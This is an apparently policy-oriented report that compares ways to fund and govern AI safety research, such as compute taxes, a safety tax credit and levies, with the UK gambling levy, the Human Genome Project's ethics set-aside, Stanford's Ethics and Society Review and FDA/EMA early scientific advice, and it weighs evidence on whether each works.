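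A company can also influence theoretical work by choosing which subjects to fund. If it pays only for research on making models obey instructions, the field can neglect the question of whether companies should build such models at all, even if every result is unbiased. Pooling money from many donors and letting somebody else choose the projects both reduce that influence. The Alignment Project is better protected on both counts than the AI Safety Fund has been since 2025, but companies can withdraw from either at any time.

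### Britain's levy on gambling companies

Britain had a similar problem with gambling research and has recently replaced donations from the industry with a compulsory levy. Gambling companies' licences used to require a contribution to research, prevention and treatment every year, but the companies chose how much to give and which organisations to give it to.

The government decided that this had failed. DCMS, the department responsible for gambling, gave two main reasons in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). Many companies did "not pay their fair share", and four large ones provided the vast majority of the money. People also suspected the industry of influencing where the money went, which damaged trust in the research and the treatment services. DCMS described this influence as a perception and didn't try to prove it. But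 suspicion alone can make a funding system fail if researchers avoid the money or the public ignores the findings.

The levy began in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the amount customers stake minus what they win back. The rate is 1.1% for online gambling, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1% or 0.2% for most other kinds, such as bingo and arcades. An online company that takes £500 million in bets and pays out £400 million in winnings has a yield of £100 million, so it owes £1.1 million. The government set different rates because some kinds of gambling are more closely linked to harm and some businesses have higher fixed costs.

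In *Gambling*, Murray (2025) told Parliament that the government had expected its levy on gambling companies to raise £90–100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in the first year, about 83% of it from online companies. A fifth of the total is for research, so gambling research in Britain now gets about £24 million a year. The Alignment Project, which has donors from several countries, has £27 million in total.

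Public bodies distribute the money from the gambling levy. The official guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, says that the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, gets most of the research share, and that health services and government bodies get the rest of the levy for treatment and prevention. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reported that the industry has no say in how these bodies spend the money. Earlier funders have also reserved a fixed percentage for one kind of research, as the American genome project did for ethics.

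The law also defines the total from which each company calculates what it owes under the levy, and companies must pay the Gambling Commission, which issues their licences, by 1 October each year. OpenAI's promise of compute had no such defined total, deadline or collector.

So far, the gambling levy has mostly produced new institutions. UK Research and Innovation has used levy money to set up a national research centre, which Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy* calls the country's largest independent centre on gambling harms. The government promised annual reports on how it spends the levy, and Murray (2026), in *Gambling*, expected the first in the summer of 2026. There is no good evidence yet on whether fewer people are harmed by gambling, and a formal review isn't due until 2030.

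Getting the money to the right people has been harder than collecting it. Some charities had relied on donations from gambling companies, which ended before the new grants were ready. In March 2026 the government had to set up a temporary fund for them, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). In an opinion article for LabourList, *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), the writer complains that the first round of prevention funding excluded some independent charities, and fears that organisations from the old system will keep their position under the new one. A levy on AI companies could have the same problem, because the groups best prepared to apply would be those the companies already fund.

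The delay is also discouraging. The Gambling Act 2005 gave the government the power to impose this levy, but the government first used it 20 years later. For most of that time, a voluntary system made it easier to put off a compulsory one. AI companies' donations could help delay a compulsory levy in the same way, though that isn't a reason for researchers to refuse them.

### Taxing chips to pay for research

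The AI proposal most like the gambling levy is a tax on the chips that companies use to train and run models. Charles Jones, the economist whose model of safety spending produced such high percentages, suggested to Gilson that the tax could pay for safety research. Like a legal minimum for safety compute, it would apply to every company at once. He did not propose a rate.

A low rate could raise a lot. If Anthropic had paid 1.1% of its nearly $10 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, the tax would have raised about $110 million in three months. That is roughly three times the whole Alignment Project, from one company. (The comparison with gambling isn't exact, because the British levy is a percentage of what companies take from customers and this would be a percentage of what they spend.)

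In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht compares a compute tax to a tariff and argues that anyone who cares about economic output should avoid it. The tax would raise the price of chips that help design medicines as well as chips that train dangerous models. This is a strong objection to a high tax meant to slow AI down, but a weaker one to a tax of about 1%, which would change few decisions about how many chips to buy. The cost of the smaller tax also has to be weighed against the value of the research it pays for, which could be large if safety research is as underfunded as the economic argument suggests.

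Albrecht also distinguishes taxing the stock of chips and data centres from taxing their use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a "token tax", a surcharge that sellers collect from customers for using AI models. They want it mainly to make up for tax revenue that governments will lose if machines replace workers, and they argue that governments could enforce it with existing methods for tracking compute. But training a new model involves no sale to a customer, so a token tax would miss most capability research, which a tax on chips would cover.

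A chip tax would also make safety research more expensive, including for universities that pay for their own compute. Exempting safety work would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. It would be simpler to tax all chips and give safety researchers larger grants.

Neither tax would automatically help safety researchers. O'Neil (2025), who suggests taxing energy, chips or computing time, wants the money to make AI benefit society in general, a goal that could cover almost anything. The British government, by contrast, has reserved the proceeds of its levy for addressing gambling harm. The levy is also hard to avoid because a company needs a British licence to take bets from British customers. AI companies need no such licence, and they could avoid a tax on chips in one country by building data centres in another.

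### A tax credit for new safety spending

A government could instead pay companies to do more safety research themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, has proposed a 25% tax credit for this research, but it has not become law. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish the findings apart from security-sensitive details, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* recommends ending the credit after ten years unless Congress renews it.

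Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on safety research. Haykel takes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, but describes it as income on which the company would pay no tax. A true credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. Exempting $10 million of income would save it only $2.1 million at the American corporate rate of 21%, or about 5% of what it spent on the research.

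The rule about new spending has a larger problem. In the example, the credit applies to all $40 million, so a company that had spent $39 million the year before would get $10 million for adding $1 million, while one that had already been spending $40 million would get nothing. A company could qualify every second year by alternating between $30 million and $40 million. Congress could avoid most of these problems by applying the credit only to spending above a fixed starting level, though it would then need a higher rate to give companies the same help.

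The tax credit also requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. Its eight research areas include data privacy, fairness and how people work with AI, all of which companies already study to improve their products. Tax officials would have to judge the claims, with advice from other agencies. Publishing the research would help, as it would under the AI Futures Project's legal minimum. But the company would still choose the projects and employ the researchers, so the credit could increase safety research without making any of it more independent. A levy, by contrast, could fund research that companies don't want anyone to do.

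The credit is also too small to change many decisions about research whose benefits go mostly to the public. A credit at rate *r* lowers the cost of a project from *c* to (1 − *r*)*c*, so a company will pay for the project if *sB* is greater than (1 − *r*)*c*. In the earlier example, a $10 million project would save the company only $5 million. With a 25% credit, the project would cost the company $7.5 million, which is still more than it would save. The company would go ahead only if the credit were above 50%.

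## Ethics funding and review at the start of research

Funding research into a technology's dangers through a levy or a tax credit doesn't make the people who build the technology use the results. Some programmes have tried to bring social and ethical questions closer to their work. The Human Genome Project reserved part of its budget for such questions, and Stanford University makes some AI grants conditional on researchers addressing them. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University and his colleagues have placed social scientists in working laboratories to raise these questions there.

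Such programmes can change how researchers think about the consequences of their work. They can also change what researchers do, such as which data they collect or what kind of device they build, and they can reduce the number of people the finished technology hurts. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. An engineer can come to care about privacy and still build the same sensor, and an employer can misuse a redesigned sensor.

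### The genome project's 5%

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to map and read human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. Its planners could see that insurers and employers might use genetic tests to turn people away, and the history of eugenics made such fears hard to dismiss. In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. He made the decision himself, in reply to a reporter's question. He set the share at 3% and raised it to 5% in 1991, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an article about a later ethics programme. The figure seems to have been a matter of judgement, like the proposal to spend a third on AI safety, though Watson rather than a group chose it.

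The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no set-aside until 1989, when Senator Al Gore questioned one of its officials at a hearing. Gore said that reserving the money would show whether the department was serious, and the department committed 3%. In 1993 Congress put NIH's share into law as "not less than 5 percent". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces this history and puts total spending by the end of fiscal 1999 at more than $76 million, about three-quarters of it from NIH.

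The programme has outlived the project, and its share came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), a leaflet from the NIH institute that now runs it. This is a much better record than that of OpenAI's promised fifth, because Congress specified both the percentage and the budget it applied to, and the institute publishes the amounts. But the programme's share barely exceeded the legal minimum between 2018 and 2021, staying between 5.1% and 5.4%, so anyone who sets a low legal minimum for AI safety shouldn't count on companies to exceed it by much.

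Most of the money went to academics. NIH invited proposals on subjects such as fairness in insurance and employment, the privacy of genetic information, testing for diseases that had no treatment, and the ownership of genetic data. By September 1991 it had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. It later added specialist centres, including one at the University of Oklahoma that works with American Indian and Alaska Native communities. By 2020 it was spending 18% of the programme's budget on training new researchers.

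The programme also had a working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine. Besides advising on grants, the group set up task forces on privacy and insurance and developed policy options.

### Effects on law and research practice

The programme's clearest link to a law was through the insurance task force. The task force's recommendations went to the White House group planning health care reform under Hillary Clinton, and then into a 1993 bill, which failed. But in 1996 Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which kept insurers from treating a genetic prediction of disease as a pre-existing condition if the person wasn't ill.

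Dolan and colleagues also credit the programme's research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information. They say its findings informed a government advisory report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, a company that had patented human genes. The court ruled against the company and ended the widely accepted practice of patenting such genes.

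These are substantial results, but it is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves because many other people wanted the same laws. One of the three authors works at a centre the programme funds, which may make the account more generous. The insurance case is the most convincing because the authors can name the task force, the White House group and the bills that included its ideas.

The programme also influenced how scientists do genetic research. Dolan and colleagues list better consent forms, NIH rules for sharing genetic data, policies for storing samples, and recommendations on when to tell participants their results. These changes in research design altered what researchers do with people's samples and data, but not the project's main scientific aim. There is much less evidence that the programme reduced harm. A law against discrimination may well reduce it, but the programme's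 record consists of laws, policies and publications, and contains no estimate of how many people would otherwise have lost a job or insurance.

### Scholarship without power

Critics have long complained that the programme produced plenty of scholarship but had no power over the science. Watson may have wanted this. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, recalled hearing him say he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, but he also said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", according to a commentary in *Science* that *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes.

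The working group's influence ended in a dispute over its independence. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned that February and accused Collins's institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, called the split of 95% for mapping genes and 5% for the social consequences "particularly absurd" and suggested 50:50.

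Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an outside review, which concluded in December 1996 that the group's task was too broad for any single body. The review recommended moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and later advisory groups mostly reviewed grants and suggested topics. In 2005 one of these groups wrote that a research programme inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of effectively presenting policy recommendations to the nation.

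In the programme's defence, Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand a direct effect on policy. Before the programme, policymakers had almost no literature to draw on about the social effects of a new technology. This defence is reasonable for individual grants but less persuasive for the whole programme, because its original goals included developing "policy options", as *We have never been ELSI researchers* recounts.

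The criticism is right about power over the science, since the grantees could study the project but couldn't delay or redirect it. It goes too far if it means that the programme achieved nothing. The policy work also continued after it moved elsewhere. The report used in the Myriad case came from a committee under the health secretary, which had a similar task to the old working group and more direct access to policymakers. A programme's funding and its advisers' independence need separate guarantees, because the law in this case protected the first without protecting the second.

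### Stanford's condition for AI grants

Stanford gave its ethics reviewers some power over researchers' funding, which the genome programme's grantees never had. American universities already have boards that protect participants in experiments, but under federal rules those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model on existing data may therefore get no ethical review, however dangerous the model could be.

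In 2020 a group of Stanford academics started the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, beginning with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant application, usually about a page long. It covers risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design decisions they will make to reduce those risks.
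2. The funder judges the applications on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They comment on it and privately score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the applications that worry it most, and decides which researchers must respond.
5. Those researchers answer the comments, usually by promising specific precautions, and may go through several rounds.
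6. The panel makes its recommendation. The funder has the final decision, and releases the money only after the process is complete.

The second step saves the panel from reading applications that would have failed anyway. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then explain why it was unlikely, so the organisers changed the first step to require applicants to say what they would do about the risk.

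The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, which together made up 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

One of the large projects was an AI tutor for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, whether the data would represent a wide range of pupils, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room. They also agreed to test it with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equality throughout.

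The result was weaker for a project on sensing stress at work, a technology that an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The researchers explained how they would protect their own data but said little about what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel passed the project after the researchers promised to explain its privacy features in their papers. Such explanations might encourage better habits in the field, but they would not stop an employer from buying the sensor.

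### How much the review changed

In the evaluation, 58% of researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. Among those who had to respond to the panel, the figure was 67%. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again. The sample was small, and the programme's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

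Interviews gave a more modest picture. Sixteen researchers from 15 projects described what the review had done to their designs:

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| Might have changed, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four described major changes. An engineering project on sensors in buildings turned privacy from a side issue into its main research question. The panel raised a relevant concern with the researcher who had already collected the data, but it was too late to act on it. This is a small piece of evidence for acting early.

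The review seems to have changed attitudes. Nearly everyone interviewed said it had made them think more deeply about the wider effects of their work. One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. But one interviewee described the later rounds of questions as busy work, and another complained that the panel listed concerns without saying how serious they were.

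Outsiders also noticed risks that the researchers had missed, as supporters of early involvement expect. The panel raised a new risk in 26 of the 35 seed projects. For example, a team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about the people who would test them but not about customers' privacy once they took the robots home, according to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the founders. But the panel suggested specific precautions for only six projects.

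Several features of the evaluation probably make the review look better than it was. Researchers from 12 of the 35 seed projects did not answer the survey. If the review had influenced none of those projects, the share influenced would fall from 58% to about 38%. Some researchers said they had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been ready to change their plans anyway. The evaluation had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand. The founders also wrote the evaluation, although people from outside the panel and the funder conducted the interviews.

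Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Even on a sceptical reading, four researchers could point to something they had done differently, which is a good result for a one-page statement and a week or two of discussion. Making the review compulsory also mattered, because 37% of the researchers whom the panel passed straight away said they would take part again only if they had to. A voluntary review would probably lose many of them.

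### Later results, and the problem of measuring harm

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in grants, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was the most common risk, found in 80% of the projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%.

The review can sometimes lead to more than a promise. In one project, researchers building a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised, while writing their statement, that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help, and the panel developed a framework for dealing with the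 misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Stanford HAI gives no newer figure for how many projects changed their designs. It also doesn't report how many researchers kept the promises they made to get funding, although this would be much easier to check than whether the finished technology did less harm. The founders planned to ask about these promises in researchers' annual reports.

A direct test of harm would need a huge number of projects. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of projects would cause serious harm without a review, and *p*₂ with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need roughly this many projects in each group:

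*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the review cut serious harm from 2% of projects to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 projects in each group to detect the difference. At Stanford's pace of a little over 30 proposals a year, that would take more than a century. But if the review raised the share of projects with a meaningful design change from 20% to 50%, each group would need only about 36 projects, and Stanford could finish in two or three years. Someone who didn't know which projects had gone through the review could compare each original proposal with what the researchers built. This trial would provide much stronger evidence than a survey, though it wouldn't show that the changes prevented harm.

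Evidence is also lacking for reviews that happen later, when researchers submit a finished paper. Some AI conferences have asked authors for a statement about the effects of their work, but authors often skip it or write very little, according to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025). This suggests that a statement is more useful before the work starts and when funding depends on it, but nobody has compared the two approaches. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences did not consider whether it shaped the research. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) found little if any data on whether the measures it recommended for funders and publishers would work.

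Stanford still uses the review. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page statement for each. Academics need such grants, but a company that develops frontier models doesn't apply to anyone for a research budget. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie its own review to something else that teams want, such as permission to hire. Compute would be a stronger incentive, since OpenAI's alignment researchers had to ask for extra chips and executives could refuse them. The reviewers would then need protection from the executives, or they could end up like the genome project's working group.

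### Social scientists in the laboratory

A review before the grant can't anticipate every decision researchers will make over the following years. Fisher's approach is to ask about those decisions as they come up. He calls it "midstream modulation" because it takes place during research and development, after the funding decision and before there is a product to regulate. It may get around Collingridge's dilemma because it relies on many small adjustments instead of one early prediction.

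A social scientist, or someone with similar training, joins a laboratory and meets each participating researcher about once a week for 12 weeks. Each conversation covers a decision that the researcher will soon have to make, and has four parts:

- **Opportunity:** the decision itself.
- **Considerations:** what the researcher needs to take into account.
- **Alternatives:** the different ways to go about it.
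- **Outcomes:** the most likely choice and what might follow from it.

Suppose a chemist has to choose a solvent. The chemist might begin with price and purity, then mention that the usual solvent is toxic, and then realise that the only reason for using it is that the laboratory always has. The visitor's job is to ask the questions that bring this out. Unlike Stanford's panel, the visitor must not suggest risks or recommend an answer, so that any change comes from the researcher's own values. (Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies have a different job, which is to reach their own judgement about the risks.)

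The visitor then sorts what happened into three stages. In the first, which Fisher and his colleagues call "de facto" modulation, social factors influence the researcher's decisions without the researcher noticing. Modulation becomes "reflexive" when the researcher notices the influence, and "deliberate" when the researcher changes what they do because of it. The chemist who realises they chose the solvent out of habit has reached the reflexive stage, and one who switches to a safer solvent has reached the deliberate stage. These stages separate changed attitudes from changed practice more clearly than Stanford's survey did.

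In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) used the method in a large German research project on Covid-19. They recruited five early-career researchers in virology, physics and engineering, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The researchers answered the same interview questions before and after the 12 weeks.

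The most common change was in whom the researchers thought their work affected. When asked at the start about the social aspects of the work, one researcher talked about the security of the building and keeping friends and family interested. At the end, the same researcher talked about benefiting society in return for public money, and their list of people with a stake in the project had grown from its partners and companies to anyone who used public spaces. Another participant changed their attitude to science communication, and a third became more sympathetic to the way the public reacts to scientific advice.

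These are mostly changes of attitude. Yaddanapudi and colleagues also record changes in behaviour for at least two of the four, but these can be as small as explaining one's work differently. Earlier studies in other laboratories reported changes to experiments, materials and safety practice, which are closer to what the method would need to achieve in an AI company. None of these studies measured later harm, and it would be very hard to trace a reduction in harm to a conversation about, for example, a solvent.

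The evidence for changed attitudes has its own weaknesses. The study had four participants, too few to generalise from, and no comparison group. After 12 weeks of questions about society, participants may simply have learned what kind of answer interested the interviewer. The interviewer also did the first analysis, although she checked her interpretations with the participants and with other researchers who use the method.

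Time is another difficulty. Holding 12 sessions with each of four researchers means 48 conversations, plus the interviews and analysis. A related study, *Left to their own devices*, followed a team of six biology students at Sheffield for ten months, during which they spent several hours a week on exercises about the social side of their project. An AI company could do this for a few teams that make especially important decisions, such as what data to train on or which behaviour to reward, but probably not for everyone.

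It would be useful to test whether Fisher's method is worth the effort. A randomised trial should be possible, since researchers have already run one of ethics training in university science and engineering laboratories. Half the teams could have the weekly conversations while the other half only kept a log of their decisions, and independent engineers could then judge which teams had changed their experiments.

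## Early advice from drug regulators

Stanford's reviewers can hold up a grant, but they can't control how the research is later used. Drug regulators have much more power. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company can ask the FDA how to test the drug years before applying. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began giving similar advice in 1996, according to *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA*. Medicine has the longest record of developers consulting a regulator early.

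Companies want this advice because mistakes in a drug trial are hard to correct, unlike the software defects that Menzies and colleagues studied, which took minutes to fix. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in people, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it on a larger group, typically for one to four years. If a phase 3 trial measures the wrong outcome, or compares the drug with a treatment that regulators consider too weak, the company may have to run another.

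### Meetings with the FDA

The FDA (2026) describes six types of meeting in its current guidance. A company can ask for a "pre-IND" meeting before it applies to start human trials, mainly to discuss animal tests, manufacturing and the first trial in people. It can ask for another at the end of phase 2, before it commits to the expensive phase 3 trials. This second meeting works as follows:

1. The company sends a written request with an agenda and no more than ten precise questions.
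2. The FDA replies within 14 days. It will probably refuse if the company won't have its phase 2 results ready.
3. At least 50 days before the meeting, the company sends a summary of those results and its plans for phase 3. The plans cover who will take part, what treatment the drug will be compared with, which outcomes the company will measure and how it will analyse them.
4. The FDA sends preliminary answers at least five days before the meeting. If they are clear enough, the company can cancel.
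5. Otherwise the two sides meet, normally within 70 days of the request, and discuss whatever remains unresolved.

Pre-IND meetings follow a similar timetable, though the FDA can choose to answer those questions only in writing.

The advice doesn't normally bind either side. A company can ignore it and risk being refused approval, and the FDA can change its mind when it sees the data. A company that wants more certainty can apply for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on a trial's design that the FDA can abandon only for limited reasons.

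### Scientific advice in Europe

*Preclinical Development of Cell-Based Products* explains that a company seeking advice from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sends its questions with the answers it would prefer and its arguments for them. A working party of up to 37 experts recommends a written reply, usually within 40 to 70 days. The committee that will later judge the application must approve the reply, and some experts sit on both bodies. In a presentation from the EMA's advice office, *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, Regnström (2017) notes that the advice reflects the standard of evidence the committee will apply. The advice covers plans for future studies, and the EMA judges the data only when the company applies.

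European advice is also voluntary, and following it doesn't guarantee approval, according to the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA). The EMA gives some advice jointly with the bodies that assess whether new drugs are worth paying for. Companies that departed from this joint advice, however, had to justify doing so when they applied, according to *A systematic review of the early dialogue frameworks*.

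### Applications with and without advice

Two studies compare European applications with and without advice. Regnström, who worked in the advice office, co-wrote both. The earlier one covers 188 applications decided from 2004 to 2007. The later one, *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos, 2015), covers 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. In both, a company counted as following the advice if its main trials matched it on the main outcome, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods.

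| Group | Approved, 2004–2007 | Approved, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 93 of 129 (72%) | 62 of 89 (70%) |
| Any advice | 44 of 59 (75%) | 106 of 143 (74%) |
| Followed the advice | 38 of 39 (97%) | 74 of 88 (84%) |
| Did not follow it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The counts for 2004–2007 were calculated from the study's odds ratios. The last two rows leave out 25 applications with advice from the later study because the researchers couldn't judge whether the company had followed the advice.

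Getting advice made almost no difference to the approval rate, and the later study's four-point gap could easily be chance. But companies that followed the advice did far better than those that didn't. In the earlier study, the odds of approval were 38 to 1 for companies that followed it and 93 to 36 for those that got none, an odds ratio of 14.7. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 111, because only one of the 39 that followed the advice failed.

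In the later study, 78% of the 90 companies that got advice before their main trials followed it, compared with 64% of the 28 that got it while those trials were running. Companies that followed late advice did about as well as those that followed early advice. These results are consistent with late advice being as good as early advice but harder to act on, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

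### How selection could produce the gap

The gap in approval rates between companies that followed the advice and those that didn't could be largely a selection effect, in which the advice appears to help only because the two groups differed to begin with. Suppose 100 experienced companies and 100 inexperienced ones all get worthless advice. Experienced companies win approval 90% of the time and inexperienced ones 40%, whether or not they follow it. If 80 of the experienced companies and 20 of the inexperienced ones follow the advice, 80% of the companies that followed it will win approval, compared with 50% of those that didn't.

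| Invented example | Approved after following advice | Approved without following it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced companies | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Inexperienced companies | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All companies | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Following the advice appears to raise the approval rate by 30 percentage points, but it makes no difference for either experienced or inexperienced companies. Researchers who knew which companies were experienced could see this by comparing companies within each group.

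Real companies differ in much the same way. In the 2004–2007 study, 84% of large companies that got advice followed it, compared with 25% of small ones, and larger companies also got approval more often. Following the advice still predicted approval after the researchers adjusted for company size. However, size is only a rough guide to experience and a poor guide to how good the drug is.

In a preliminary analysis of 148 of these applications, Aronsson adjusted for ratings of the clinical evidence as well as for company size. The odds of approval were still 9.6 times as high for companies that had followed advice as for all the others, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 78. Adjusting for the evidence may remove some of the real benefit of advice, because good advice should lead to better evidence.

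Hofer and colleagues had a record of what companies had planned before they got advice from regulators. Regulators found 79 of 118 proposed trial designs unacceptable. Fifty of those companies changed their designs as advised, and 43 of them (86%) won approval. Of the 29 that didn't change theirs, 12 (41%) won approval. All 79 started with an unacceptable design, so good companies starting with better designs can't explain the gap. Differences in which companies were able to change still could. A company that can afford a longer trial may also have more money for everything else, and one with a promising drug has more reason to pay for a longer trial.

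Regulators' objections at review suggest that selection explains part of the gap. Applications that followed the advice also got through review faster, in an average of 367 days compared with 428.

| Average number of major objections | Followed the advice | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing quality and preclinical work | 1.64 | 4.25 |
| Whether the drug works | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| Safety in patients | 0.86 | 1.42 |
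| Total | 5.16 | 9.58 |

More than half the difference in objections concerns manufacturing and preclinical work, such as animal tests. Advice on the design of a clinical trial can't improve manufacturing. Some companies may have received advice on manufacturing too, but the simplest explanation is that the companies that followed the advice on trials were more competent in general.

Selection can also hide a benefit of early advice. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants in Europe had asked for advice and 18 had not. Most of the drugs from those 18 were not new in their class, so their developers could copy earlier trials. If companies tend to ask for advice about harder cases, equal approval rates in the two groups could mean that the advice helped.

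All these comparisons also leave out drugs that never reached an application. Advice that persuades a company to abandon a hopeless drug saves money and spares patients a pointless trial, but approval rates don't reflect these benefits. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* took a better approach by following 59 medicines from the time their developers sought advice.

The advice probably helps companies avoid trials that regulators would reject, since it comes from the people who set the standard. The size of the benefit is unknown, and approval measures what regulators accept rather than how much patients gain.

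### A stronger test of close contact

The best evidence on intensive advice comes from an American programme that began in 2012. If early results suggest that a drug for a serious condition is much better than existing treatments, the FDA can call it a "breakthrough therapy". Senior officials then advise the company in detail on matters such as which patients to study and what to compare the drug with, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

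Breakthrough drugs are promising by definition, so comparing them directly with other drugs would be misleading. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) used statistical matching to find drugs from before 2012 that resembled the later breakthrough drugs. They then compared the change in development time between these earlier drugs and the breakthrough drugs with the change over the same period for drugs that did not resemble breakthroughs. This removes any fixed difference between promising and ordinary drugs, as well as trends that affected both.

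The programme cut time in clinical development by 23%. It helped less experienced companies most, as one would expect if companies were learning from the FDA. Chandra and colleagues also found no increase in harmful side effects reported after approval. They counted these per patient because doctors may prescribe a breakthrough drug more often.

This is much stronger evidence than the European comparisons, though the researchers could match only on features they could observe. One of the four authors worked at the FDA. The programme also made trials less complex, which may have removed waste but may also have left doctors knowing less about how well the drugs work. A count of side effects wouldn't show that loss of knowledge.

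### Fees and deadlines

Critics worry about close contact between drug companies and regulators partly because the companies help pay for the regulators' work. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies under a law that Congress has to renew every five years. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

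In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and later ten, and the deadline for drugs that the FDA considers a priority was six months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Any harm from the deadlines has to be weighed against the benefit to patients of getting a good drug more than a year sooner.

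The negotiations over fees also cover early advice. BIO (2025), a trade association for biotechnology companies, lists what each renewal added, including a 21-day limit for answering some meeting requests and two new types of meeting.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether the deadlines made reviewers rush. After the six-month deadline was introduced, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals had shown no such peak before 1992.

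They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. An earlier study by Carpenter had similar results after he corrected errors that the FDA pointed out. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later had one of these problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

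Selection could explain the link here too. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline, and the doubtful drugs would then cause more trouble even if nobody had rushed. But the link remained when Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and when they compared the drugs with others that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed.

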